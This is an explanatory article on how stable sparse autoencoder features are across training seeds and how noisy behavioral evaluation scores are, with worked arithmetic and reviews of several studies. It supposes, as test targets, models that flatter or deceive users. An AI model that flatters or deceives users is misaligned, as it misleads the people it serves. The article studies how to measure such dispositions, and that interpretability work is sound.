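# Seed and run variability of sparse autoencoder features and behavioral evaluation scores

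## Features, training seeds, behavioral scores and reliability

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on many activations to rebuild each one from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, or a "latent" in some papers. In *Towards monosemanticity*, an early paper on the method from 2023, Anthropic researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

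Some researchers hope to use these features to explain a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations, such as flattering or deceiving users. Linking a feature to a disposition requires measuring the feature and obtaining a behavioral score, a number that summarizes how often or how strongly the model shows the behavior in a test. Both measurements depend partly on chance. The features depend on the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, especially the starting weights. The score depends on the tokens the model happened to produce and the wording of the prompts, among other things.

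### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

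Each feature corresponds to one row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from the input activation, multiplies the result by the feature's row and adds another offset. The ReLU function then replaces negative values with zero, which gives the feature's activation. The feature's column is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's activation and adds the results, so $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions in which most of the weights are zero.

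During training, the software adjusts both matrices and the offsets to lower a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes the total size of the feature activations, which makes a ReLU SAE sparse. For example, suppose a single feature points exactly along an activation of length $a$. The loss is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore switches weak features off, but it also shrinks strong ones below their proper size, which Gao and colleagues consider a drawback.

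A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest values on each token, setting the rest to zero. If five features have raw values of 3.1, 0.4, 2.2, −0.5 and 0.9, ReLU leaves four of them active, while TopK with $k = 2$ leaves only 3.1 and 2.2. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly, whereas with a ReLU SAE she has to tune $\lambda$ to get the average number she wants.

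Doubling the length of a feature's decoder direction while halving its activation would leave $\hat{x}$ unchanged but lower the penalty. The standard training recipe prevents this by holding every decoder direction at length one, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out. Even with this constraint, the loss has many local minima, places where no small change to the weights improves it, and SAEs that start from different seeds can settle in different minima with partly different features.

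### Matching features from two runs

Two SAEs are hard to compare directly because their features have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a shuffled SAE. Randomly reordering the rows of a trained SAE's encoder, and the columns of its decoder to match, gives an SAE that computes exactly the same function with the same features, but feature 17 of the original may now be feature 9,204. Comparing features by number would wrongly suggest that the two SAEs have nothing in common, so researchers first have to decide which feature in one corresponds to which in the other.

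Features are usually compared by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For directions of length one, it equals the dot product. Most studies count two features as the same when their cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Still, two features that only just meet this threshold are far from identical, since only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

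Two rules for pairing features are common. Here are invented cosines between three features of SAE A and three of SAE B:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbor matching pairs each feature of A with the closest feature of B. Suppose A1 matches B1 with a similarity of 0.95, A2 also matches B1 at 0.80, and A3 matches B3 at 0.40. With a threshold of 0.7, two of A's three features have a match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule because it takes little compute and gives a separate result for each feature. But the rule can use the same feature twice, as it does with B1 here, and the match rate depends on whether matching starts from A or B. Starting from B, only B1 has a neighbor above 0.7, so one of B's three features has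 a match.

One-to-one matching uses each feature only once and chooses the pairing with the largest sum of cosines. With three features on each side, there are six possible pairings, and the best is A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3, with a sum of 1.90. B1 is paired with A1, which matches it more closely than A2 does. A2 is therefore paired with B2 at 0.55, below the threshold, so one feature in three counts as shared, whichever side is counted. With thousands of features, there are too many pairings to try, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the best one efficiently.

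Some studies report an average instead of a count. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the mean cosine over the best one-to-one pairing, ignoring signs, which is 0.63 in this example. The same two SAEs agree by 67%, 33% or 0.63 depending on the rule, so figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use comparable rules. Paulo and Belrose's own definition is stricter than these. They run the matching once on decoder directions and once on encoder rows, and count a feature as shared only if both runs pick the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

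A reason for wanting more than decoder directions is that two features can point the same way and still be active on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, a study of image models, measures the whole difference between what two features add to the activations, relative to the size of what one of them adds. With unit-length directions it equals

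$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions coincide ($c = 1$) and the strengths are equal ($r = 1$) but $\rho$ is only 0.5, the expression comes to 1. The gap between the two features is then as large as the feature itself, although a test based on decoder directions would call them a perfect match.

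### What a behavioral score estimates

To test a model for flattery, for example, a tester might write 100 prompts in which a user shows off weak work. The model replies to each prompt, and a second language model, the judge, marks each reply as flattering or not. If the judge marks 50 replies as flattering, the score is 0.50.

That number can stand for performance on the test's fixed set of questions or for performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates the two. A claim about a disposition needs the wider target, because it concerns how the model treats similar poems in general, not just these 100.

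*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into variance from the choice of questions and variance from the model answering the same question differently each time. Suppose a model flatters the user with probability 0.9 on half of all prompts and 0.1 on the other half. The variance between prompts is 0.16 and the variance between replies to the same prompt is 0.09, for a total of 0.25. With 100 prompts and one reply to each, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$. Ten replies per prompt reduce it to 0.041, but no number of replies can reduce it below 0.04 without more prompts.

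Questions and replies are two entries in a longer list of things that can move a behavioral score:

- Sampled tokens. The model gives every possible next token a probability and the software draws one at random, so the same prompt gets different replies. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up.
- Numerical nondeterminism. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, and the reply ought to be the same every time. But computers round, and the sum of many rounded numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the hardware or with how many requests a server handles at once. Where two tokens are nearly tied, that can swap them, and the rest of the reply may go a different way.
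- Test items. Another 100 prompts on the same theme would be a little easier or harder to flatter about.
- Prompt wording. The tester can phrase the same instruction in many ways or change its format. These variants are a fair test of noise only if they all measure the same thing, a condition that Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, states explicitly.
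- The judge. Another judge model, or the same one with other instructions, may draw the line between politeness and flattery elsewhere.
- The fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often on narrow data. Repeating it with a new seed produces different weights and possibly different behavior.

A claim that a training method makes models flatter their users has to account for variation between training seeds as noise. This variation doesn't matter if the question is only how one particular set of weights behaves.

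More data removes some of this noise and leaves the rest alone. If a tester averages over $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $M$ judges, with $R$ replies for each combination, Messing's formula for the variance of the score is, leaving out the terms for interactions,

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{NVMR}.$$

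A typical test uses one wording and one judge. Using ten times as many items shrinks the item and reply terms but leaves the wording and judge terms unchanged. The tester also cannot measure those two terms from the data. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that when one judge scores every response under one prompt, the data contain no variation across judges or prompts, so the judge's errors mix with the apparent differences between responses and no later calculation can separate them.

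### Reliability and validity

Reliability puts the noise in proportion. It is the share of the variance in a measure that reflects real differences between the things measured:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{error variance}}.$$

A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between the things measured and 30% comes from measurement error. Under the usual assumptions, reliability also equals the correlation between two repeated sets of measurements, so researchers often estimate it by measuring everything twice.

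Because reliability is a proportion, it depends on both the test and the population. Suppose a flattery score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among models whose true rates have a standard deviation of 0.10, its reliability is 0.0100/0.0125, or 0.80. Among fine-tuned versions of a single model, whose true rates have a standard deviation of only 0.03, its reliability is 0.26. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, calls the size of the error absolute reliability and the proportion relative reliability, and warns that researchers often confuse them. Here "reliability" always means the proportion.

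One could estimate the reliability of a feature measurement by, for example, measuring a feature's average activation in many models with one SAE, repeating this with the matching feature of another SAE, and correlating the two sets of numbers. This reliability is different from the chance that a feature has a match in a second SAE, which is estimated by counting matches between dictionaries.

Validity is whether a score measures what its name claims. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) uses a demanding definition, under which the attribute must exist in the model and changes in it must cause changes in the score. A score can be reliable but completely invalid by this definition. If the judge marks every agreement with the user as flattery, a model that agrees only when the user is right will get the same high flattery score on every repetition. Similarly, running a test at temperature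 zero makes the replies nearly repeatable, but most people don't use models that way, so the measured behavior may be unrepresentative.

### Two ways to link a feature to a disposition

The phrase "this feature is linked to flattery" can mean two things, and the noise enters each of them differently.

A researcher can test whether a model tends to flatter when the feature is active. She collects 1,000 of the model's replies, records how active the feature was during each and whether the judge called the reply flattering, and correlates the two. She can also compare models to test whether those in which the feature is more active on average flatter more. For this she correlates each model's average activation on the test prompts with its flattery score.

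A feature can correlate with a behavior within each model without explaining differences between models. Suppose a feature is equally active in 20 models whenever a user asks for praise. Each model flatters more when users ask for praise, so the feature correlates positively with flattery within every model. But its average activation is the same in all 20, so it can't explain why some of them flatter twice as often as others.

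*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes a similar split in psychology between research on experimental effects and research on differences between individuals. Krajcsi explains why a measure that suits one may not suit the other. An effect of about the same size in everyone is easy to detect, but it leaves little true variance between people, so its reliability is low. Similarly, a prompt that makes every model flatter users to the same degree would demonstrate the effect very well but would be a poor way to rank models.

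A study across 20 models has 20 data points however many replies each model gives, and extra replies only make each point more precise. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends that researchers fix the unit of analysis in advance. Using the same prompts for every model helps because an unusually hard set then shifts all the scores together, but the models may still differ in which prompts trigger the behavior.

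The same feature is harder to identify across models. Within one model, a single SAE gives one fixed feature, and the seed matters only for whether another SAE would produce the same one. Separately trained models have their own activation spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions, so a cosine between directions from two of them is meaningless. Researchers can instead compare how the features respond to the same text, or study only fine-tuned versions of one model and apply a single SAE to all of them. The second option keeps the feature's direction fixed, but these models may differ little in their true flattery rates, which lowers the reliability of the score, as in the 0.26 case above. Low reliability in either measure tends to shrink the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation.

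## How many features two training runs share

The first reports on this question, by Braun and colleagues in 2024 and Leask and colleagues in 2025, compared SAEs trained with different seeds on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. According to Paulo and Belrose, more than 90% of the features matched. Those were ReLU SAEs with fairly small dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained larger TopK SAEs and found far less agreement.

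Balagansky and colleagues got encouraging results when they matched features between neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, which probably made the features easier to match. SAEs that start alike may end up alike for that reason alone, so only a comparison across different seeds can test stability.

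### Two seeds

Paulo and Belrose's main experiment uses Pythia 160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the model's sixth feedforward network, a component that processes each token separately. Both SAEs were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only their starting weights, which were set by the random seed, differed, so any difference between their features comes from the seed. Independent research groups would also order their data differently, so their SAEs might share fewer features than these two.

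The two SAEs share 42% of their features under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires both encoder rows and decoder directions to match. The figure is the same in the 2025 preprint and the 2026 ICLR conference version.

Matching each feature to its nearest neighbor instead of using the Hungarian algorithm gives essentially the same share, because both methods pick the same partner for most features. The pairs also fall into two fairly distinct groups, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agree on a partner and 0.33 where they disagree. Most unmatched features are therefore well below the 0.7 threshold. The choice of threshold still affects the share somewhat, because an average of 0.72 means that many of the agreed pairs are close to 0.7 or below it.

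On Llama 3 8B, which is about 50 times larger than Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. The larger number of features may partly explain the low overlap. When Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time on Pythia 160M, SAEs with more features shared a smaller fraction of them. Raising $k$, the number of features active on each token, also lowered the shared fraction, while longer training raised it. The fraction was roughly constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

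Feature absorption is one possible reason that two runs learn different features. In absorption, a specific feature, such as one for the token "lion", takes over from a general one, such as "starts with the letter L", so the general feature is inactive where it should be active. Paulo and Belrose doubt that this is the main cause, because longer training tends to increase absorption but made the SAEs agree more. They attribute the differences to the many local minima of the loss, and suggest that TopK adds to these differences because a tiny change in an activation can switch one feature off and another on.

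### Nine seeds

If each run finds some of the model's features and misses others, training more SAEs should eventually produce a match for every feature. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M and compared all 36 pairs among the nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

If every feature had a 42% chance of a match in each new run, independently of the other runs, only about 1.3% of features ($0.58^8$) would have no match in eight runs. The actual figure is 35%, so features must differ widely in their reappearance probability, the chance that a given feature has a match in another run. If the other pairs of SAEs overlap about as much as the first pair, the 65% of features that match at least once must match in about two thirds of the other runs on average. A randomly chosen feature that is linked to a behavior could therefore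 be one that nearly every SAE would find, or one that no other SAE in the set contains.

The share of features without a match falls slowly as more runs are added. Paulo and Belrose fitted curves to this decline and found that one leveling off above zero fit significantly better than one that keeps falling toward zero. This suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many runs were added, although nine runs are few for predicting the effect of adding many more.

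How often a feature is active only partly predicts whether it will recur. The most frequently active features had matches in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, however, a sizable number of unmatched features were active more often than the typical feature with eight matches.

### Interpretable features found in one run

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unmatched features have recognizable meanings or could be dismissed as noise. They showed a larger language model 40 passages for each feature and asked it for a short explanation of when the feature is active. The larger model then used that explanation to try to tell 100 passages that activate the feature from 100 that don't. Guessing would score 0.5, and the average explanation scored 0.72.

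Features that recurred in more SAEs had higher explanation scores on average, but a significant fraction of the features found in only one run also scored well. For example, one such feature is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such features are. They conclude that any single run probably misses some interpretable features.

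However, a good explanation of a feature is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns are constrained to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. If partly random features can be nearly as easy to explain, the Supreme Court feature could be a real pattern in the text without being a unit of the model's computation.

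Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a complete, universal list of the features the model truly uses. They think researchers can divide the activation space into categories in several useful ways, and then divide it further. Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for instance, that it will never lie, but that hope is hard to maintain if the list changes with the seed.

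The experiment doesn't show whether a true list of features exists. If a model had far more features than an SAE can hold, each run could learn a different subset of them, so two runs could learn different features even though all of those features were real. Experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, can test this possibility.

### The case for higher agreement

Song and colleagues accept that SAEs often disagree but reject the pessimism. They argue that high agreement is attainable with the right type of SAE and the right settings, and that researchers should measure it routinely. They call their measure, the mean cosine over the best one-to-one pairing, the mean correlation coefficient:

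$$\text{MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i, b_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature directions from dictionaries $A$ and $B$, $M$ is a one-to-one pairing of these features, and $n$ is the number of pairs, which equals the size of the smaller dictionary. The bars take the absolute value of the dot product. Song and colleagues use the formula to measure agreement between two SAEs from different training runs, and also to measure how well a single trained SAE recovered a known set of true features.

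The theoretical argument starts from the spark condition. A dictionary meets this condition at sparsity $k$ if no two different lists of feature activations, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, produce the same model activation. Three directions in a plane fail at $k = 2$, for instance, because the first and second can combine to reach the same point as the first and third. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a dictionary can have many more features than dimensions and still meet the condition when $k$ is small.

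Song and colleagues adapt a 2015 theorem by Hillar and Sommer. It applies to two dictionaries that both meet the spark condition and both reconstruct the same sufficiently varied data exactly, using at most $k$ features for each data point. Such dictionaries are identical except for the order and scaling of their features, even if they were trained from different seeds.

A TopK SAE uses at most $k$ features by construction, and training reduces its reconstruction error. The spark condition holds if the encoder recovers every list $f$ from the activation that the decoder produces from it. Two different lists then can't produce the same activation, because the encoder returns only one list for each activation.

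Real SAEs don't meet all these conditions. Their reconstructions are never exact, and the theorem's guarantee depends on a data set of

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

suitably chosen points, where $d$ is the number of features. Even with 16 features and $k = 3$, this comes to 940,800 points. With 16,384 features and $k = 20$, it is more than $10^{130}$. Much less data may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives only a sufficient amount. It explains why agreement is possible but can't predict how much of it a particular SAE will reach.

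To test the idea, Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 16 known directions in an eight-dimensional space, mixing three of them at random for each of 50,000 data points. They then trained SAEs with 16 features. TopK SAEs, with $k$ set to the correct value of 3, scored 0.97 for recovery of the true directions, while standard ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. The scores between runs settled at similar levels.

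The two scores diverged when the SAE had the wrong number of features. With 160 features for 80 true directions, TopK SAEs scored 0.95 against the truth but only 0.77 against each other. An SAE with more features than it needs learns several close to each true direction, and different runs learn different sets of near-duplicates. With 80 features for 800 true directions, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60, because the SAE had too few features to represent every direction. Two runs can therefore disagree a lot even when a true list of features exists and each run has found most of it, so the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found is compatible with both views of what features are.

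Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on real activations from layer 8 of Pythia 160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds for each setting. TopK SAEs reached a mean similarity of about 0.80 (0.82 in the detailed results), and 0.79 on the larger Gemma 2 2B. Paired features with higher cosines also had more similar explanations: when another language model rated the similarity of their explanations on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs with cosines below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

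Here the frequency pattern was simpler than in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. Average similarity rose from 0.51 for features active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million to 0.96 for the most active ones. This could matter for research on dispositions, because a feature specific to deception, for example, might be active on very little ordinary text and so be among the features that two runs are least likely to share.

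### Why 0.80 and 42% are compatible

A mean similarity of 0.80 sounds like much better agreement than a shared fraction of 42%, but both can be true of the same pair of SAEs. Suppose 42% of the pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and the other 58% have a cosine of 0.68. The mean is

$$0.42 \times 0.97 + 0.58 \times 0.68 \approx 0.80,$$

yet only 42% of the pairs reach the threshold of 0.7. In general, a mean of 0.80 is possible with any shared fraction from one third upward. At the lower limit, a third of the pairs match perfectly and the rest fall just short of 0.7.

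Song and colleagues report that about 17% of their TopK pairs have cosines below 0.58, which puts their SAEs above that lower limit. For the overall mean to reach 0.82, the remaining 83% must average at least 0.89, which requires at least 54% of all pairs to be above 0.7. Judged by decoder directions alone, between 54% and 83% of the features in their experiment are therefore shared.

Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to match, which can greatly lower the count. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both standards to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of features had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some feature of another run, but only 1.7% also met the encoder requirement. The gap was much smaller in other settings, so there is no fixed conversion between the two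 standards.

Paulo and Belrose's SAEs agreed less than Song and colleagues' did, so the different measures explain only part of the gap between the two results. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the pairs on which the two matchings agree average 0.72 and the rest average 0.33, so the mean over all pairs must be below 0.72, whereas Song and colleagues report 0.80. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had twice as many features and came from a different part of the model. Song and colleagues also tried values of $k$ from 20 to 640 and reported the one with the highest agreement, which was 20. Fewer features and a smaller $k$ were among the changes that raised overlap in Paulo and Belrose's tests. A score of 0.80 is best read as what a well-chosen TopK SAE can reach, and 42% as what one might get without choosing settings for agreement.

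### Why the rankings of TopK and ReLU differ

The two papers also disagree about which kind of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at similar levels of sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse. Their mean similarities for four kinds of SAE were:

| Type of SAE | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
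| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A gated SAE decides whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, and a JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own activation threshold.

Dead features, which are almost never active, explain part of the low ReLU score. Song and colleagues' standard SAE on Pythia 160M had many of them. Training barely shapes such a feature, so it is unlikely to resemble any feature in another run. The mean counts every feature equally, including those that contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so a ReLU SAE could score 0.47 even if its active features were stable across runs.

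The ReLU SAEs also differed in design. Song and colleagues let the length of each decoder direction vary, instead of fixing it at one, and multiplied the sparsity penalty by that length. They chose the settings for each type separately to maximize its agreement, so, unlike Paulo and Belrose, they did not compare the types at equal sparsity. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on one model and 0.74 on the other, which suggests that a ranking from a single model may not hold for others.

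Gerasimov and colleagues agree with Paulo and Belrose on stability, since almost none of the features in their ReLU SAEs were unstable. But at comparable sparsity, those SAEs explained much less of the variance in the activations than TopK SAEs did. Two runs may agree more easily when both capture only the most prominent patterns. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that JumpReLU was more stable than TopK with a similar reconstruction at the higher sparsity levels they tried, so greater stability does not always mean worse reconstruction.

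On this evidence, the early reports of more than 90% agreement were probably correct for the SAEs they examined. That level of agreement doesn't carry over to large TopK SAEs, and a ReLU SAE with many dead features can look very unstable if the comparison includes its dead features.

### Comparison with random dictionaries

A similarity score is hard to judge without knowing what two unrelated dictionaries would score. For nearest-neighbor similarity, one can estimate this by filling two dictionaries with random directions and running the same comparison. Each feature has $N$ chances to find a close neighbor, so the average best cosine is well above zero. In a space with many dimensions $D$, it is roughly

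$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{D}}.$$

For 16,384 features in the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M, this gives about 0.16, so Song and colleagues' 0.80 is far above chance. Their artificial data have only eight dimensions, where the nearest of 16 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.68, ignoring sign. One-to-one pairing lowers this somewhat, so the standard SAE's 0.63 may be little better than chance, while TopK's 0.97 is well above it.

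*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* proposes reporting every stability score next to the score of a random dictionary. In its experiments with limited computing power, the reconstruction error could level off while the similarity between decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random level. Stopping training at that point would have produced an SAE that reconstructed the activations well but used features that hardly any other run would find. Longer training raised the agreement between directions, but agreement in when the features were active improved more slowly.

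In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu measured the delay on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by about the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between TopK decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and leveled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level. The random level was therefore about 0.30, nearly twice the estimate for Pythia 160M, so a score of 0.73 indicates less agreement beyond chance in the small model than it would in Pythia.

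These results agree with Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap grows with training. They also suggest that some of the published disagreement between runs comes from stopping training too early. Undertraining is unlikely to explain all of it, because Paulo and Belrose's SAEs processed eight billion tokens, 16 times as many as those of Song and colleagues, and still agreed less.

### Training SAEs to agree

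Several groups have changed the training procedure to make runs agree more. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) first shows that two runs can have identical dictionaries and still activate different features on the same token. For example, if a dictionary has two features at right angles and two more between them in the same plane, an SAE could rebuild any activation in that plane from either pair. This is a serious problem for anyone linking features to behavior, because the link depends on when a feature is active as well as its direction.

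Their identifiable SAE, or iSAE, changes a TopK SAE in two ways. The first, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ values that are largest in absolute size, including negative ones, so one feature can cover two opposite directions that often need separate features in an ordinary TopK SAE. The second is a penalty that pushes features likely to be active together toward right angles, which makes it harder to swap one combination of features for another. A variant, iSAE-ME, also has a more powerful encoder that refines its choice of features over five steps.

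Nelson and colleagues tested all of these on Pythia 160M, with 4,096 features and $k = 40$. They measured the mean similarity of the paired directions and the overlap in activity, which is the number of features active in both runs on a token divided by the number active in either.

| Type of SAE | Similarity of directions | Overlap in activity | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
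| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

An overlap of 0.398 means roughly 23 of the 40 features active on a token are the same in both runs, even though the directions of the TopK SAEs have a mean similarity above 0.8. The iSAE raises this to about 28 of 40, but its reconstruction error is about 8% higher.

The penalty doesn't explain this gain, because AbsTopK does better still without it, at about 31 of 40. On activations from an image model, the iSAE had the highest overlap in activity, at 0.585 against 0.519 for TopK, although AbsTopK again had the most similar directions. The penalty's value therefore seems to depend on the model. No single version improved both stability and reconstruction on these real activations, although Nelson and colleagues present their method as improving both. The iSAE was more stable than TopK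 but less accurate, and the reverse was true of the iSAE-ME. On artificial data the iSAE-ME was almost perfectly stable, so they suspect that the remaining problem lies in the optimization rather than the encoder's design.

Other proposals constrain the encoder or impose an order on the features. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder row to its decoder direction by fixing their dot product at 1, and reports higher similarity between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) reports better consistency than Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Matryoshka SAEs are a fairly weak baseline for consistency, since Song and colleagues' scored only 0.63 on Pythia 160M and 0.58 on Gemma 2 2B, well below TopK on both.

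Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler remedy, weight regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Because the decoder directions are held at length one, the penalty acts only on the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 70M, using three seeds. With the penalty, the share of live features that met a strict rule like Paulo and Belrose's rose from under 2% to about 35%.

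The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the penalty also killed about 90% of the features, leaving only 1,699 alive at $k = 40$. The percentage of shared features rose more than tenfold, but their number only roughly doubled, from fewer than 330 (under 2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). The starting percentage was also unusually low compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, so an SAE that starts with a higher percentage might gain less.

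The surviving features seemed more useful for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. Steering produced the expected change in 13.0% of attempts with features from the regularized SAE and 6.3% with features from the ordinary SAE. But Jedryszek and Crook steered only with features that had a valid explanation. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the regularized SAE. Counting the unexplained features as failures would lower the regularized SAE's success rate to 8.0%.

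Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. If so, an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar features without any penalty on its weights. Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more is consistent with this explanation, but Jedryszek and Crook left the direct comparison to future work.

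## Which features recur across ninety-six training runs

Nine runs are enough to show that some features recur more often than others, but too few to estimate precisely how often any one feature recurs. If a feature matches in four of the other eight SAEs, its true chance of recurring could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same activations, which narrows the range to roughly 40% to 60% for a feature that matches in half of the other runs.

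### Measuring reappearance probability

One of the 96 SAEs serves as the anchor, and each of its features is compared with all the features of the other $N = 95$ SAEs. A run contains a match if its closest feature has a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability of anchor feature $i$ is the fraction of runs that contain a match:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}.$$

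Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the direction of the anchor feature and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of feature $j$ in run $k$. $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A feature with matches in 57 of the 95 runs has $\hat{p}_i = 0.60$.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95, which requires matches in at least 91 of the 95 runs. They call a feature unstable if its probability is at most 0.05, which means no more than four matches. Most of their analysis compares these two classes and leaves out the features in between.

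The main experiment uses TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and $k = 64$, trained on residual stream activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Each SAE processed the same one billion tokens of web text in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights.

The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable, so the other 38% must average about 0.6 to produce that mean. These shares are approximate, because another table in the paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same model, layer and dictionary size. They also depend on the cutoffs. Among features with good explanations, 6,547 had a probability of at least 0.95 and another 1,053 fell between 0.90 and 0.95, so a slightly lower cutoff would noticeably enlarge the stable class.

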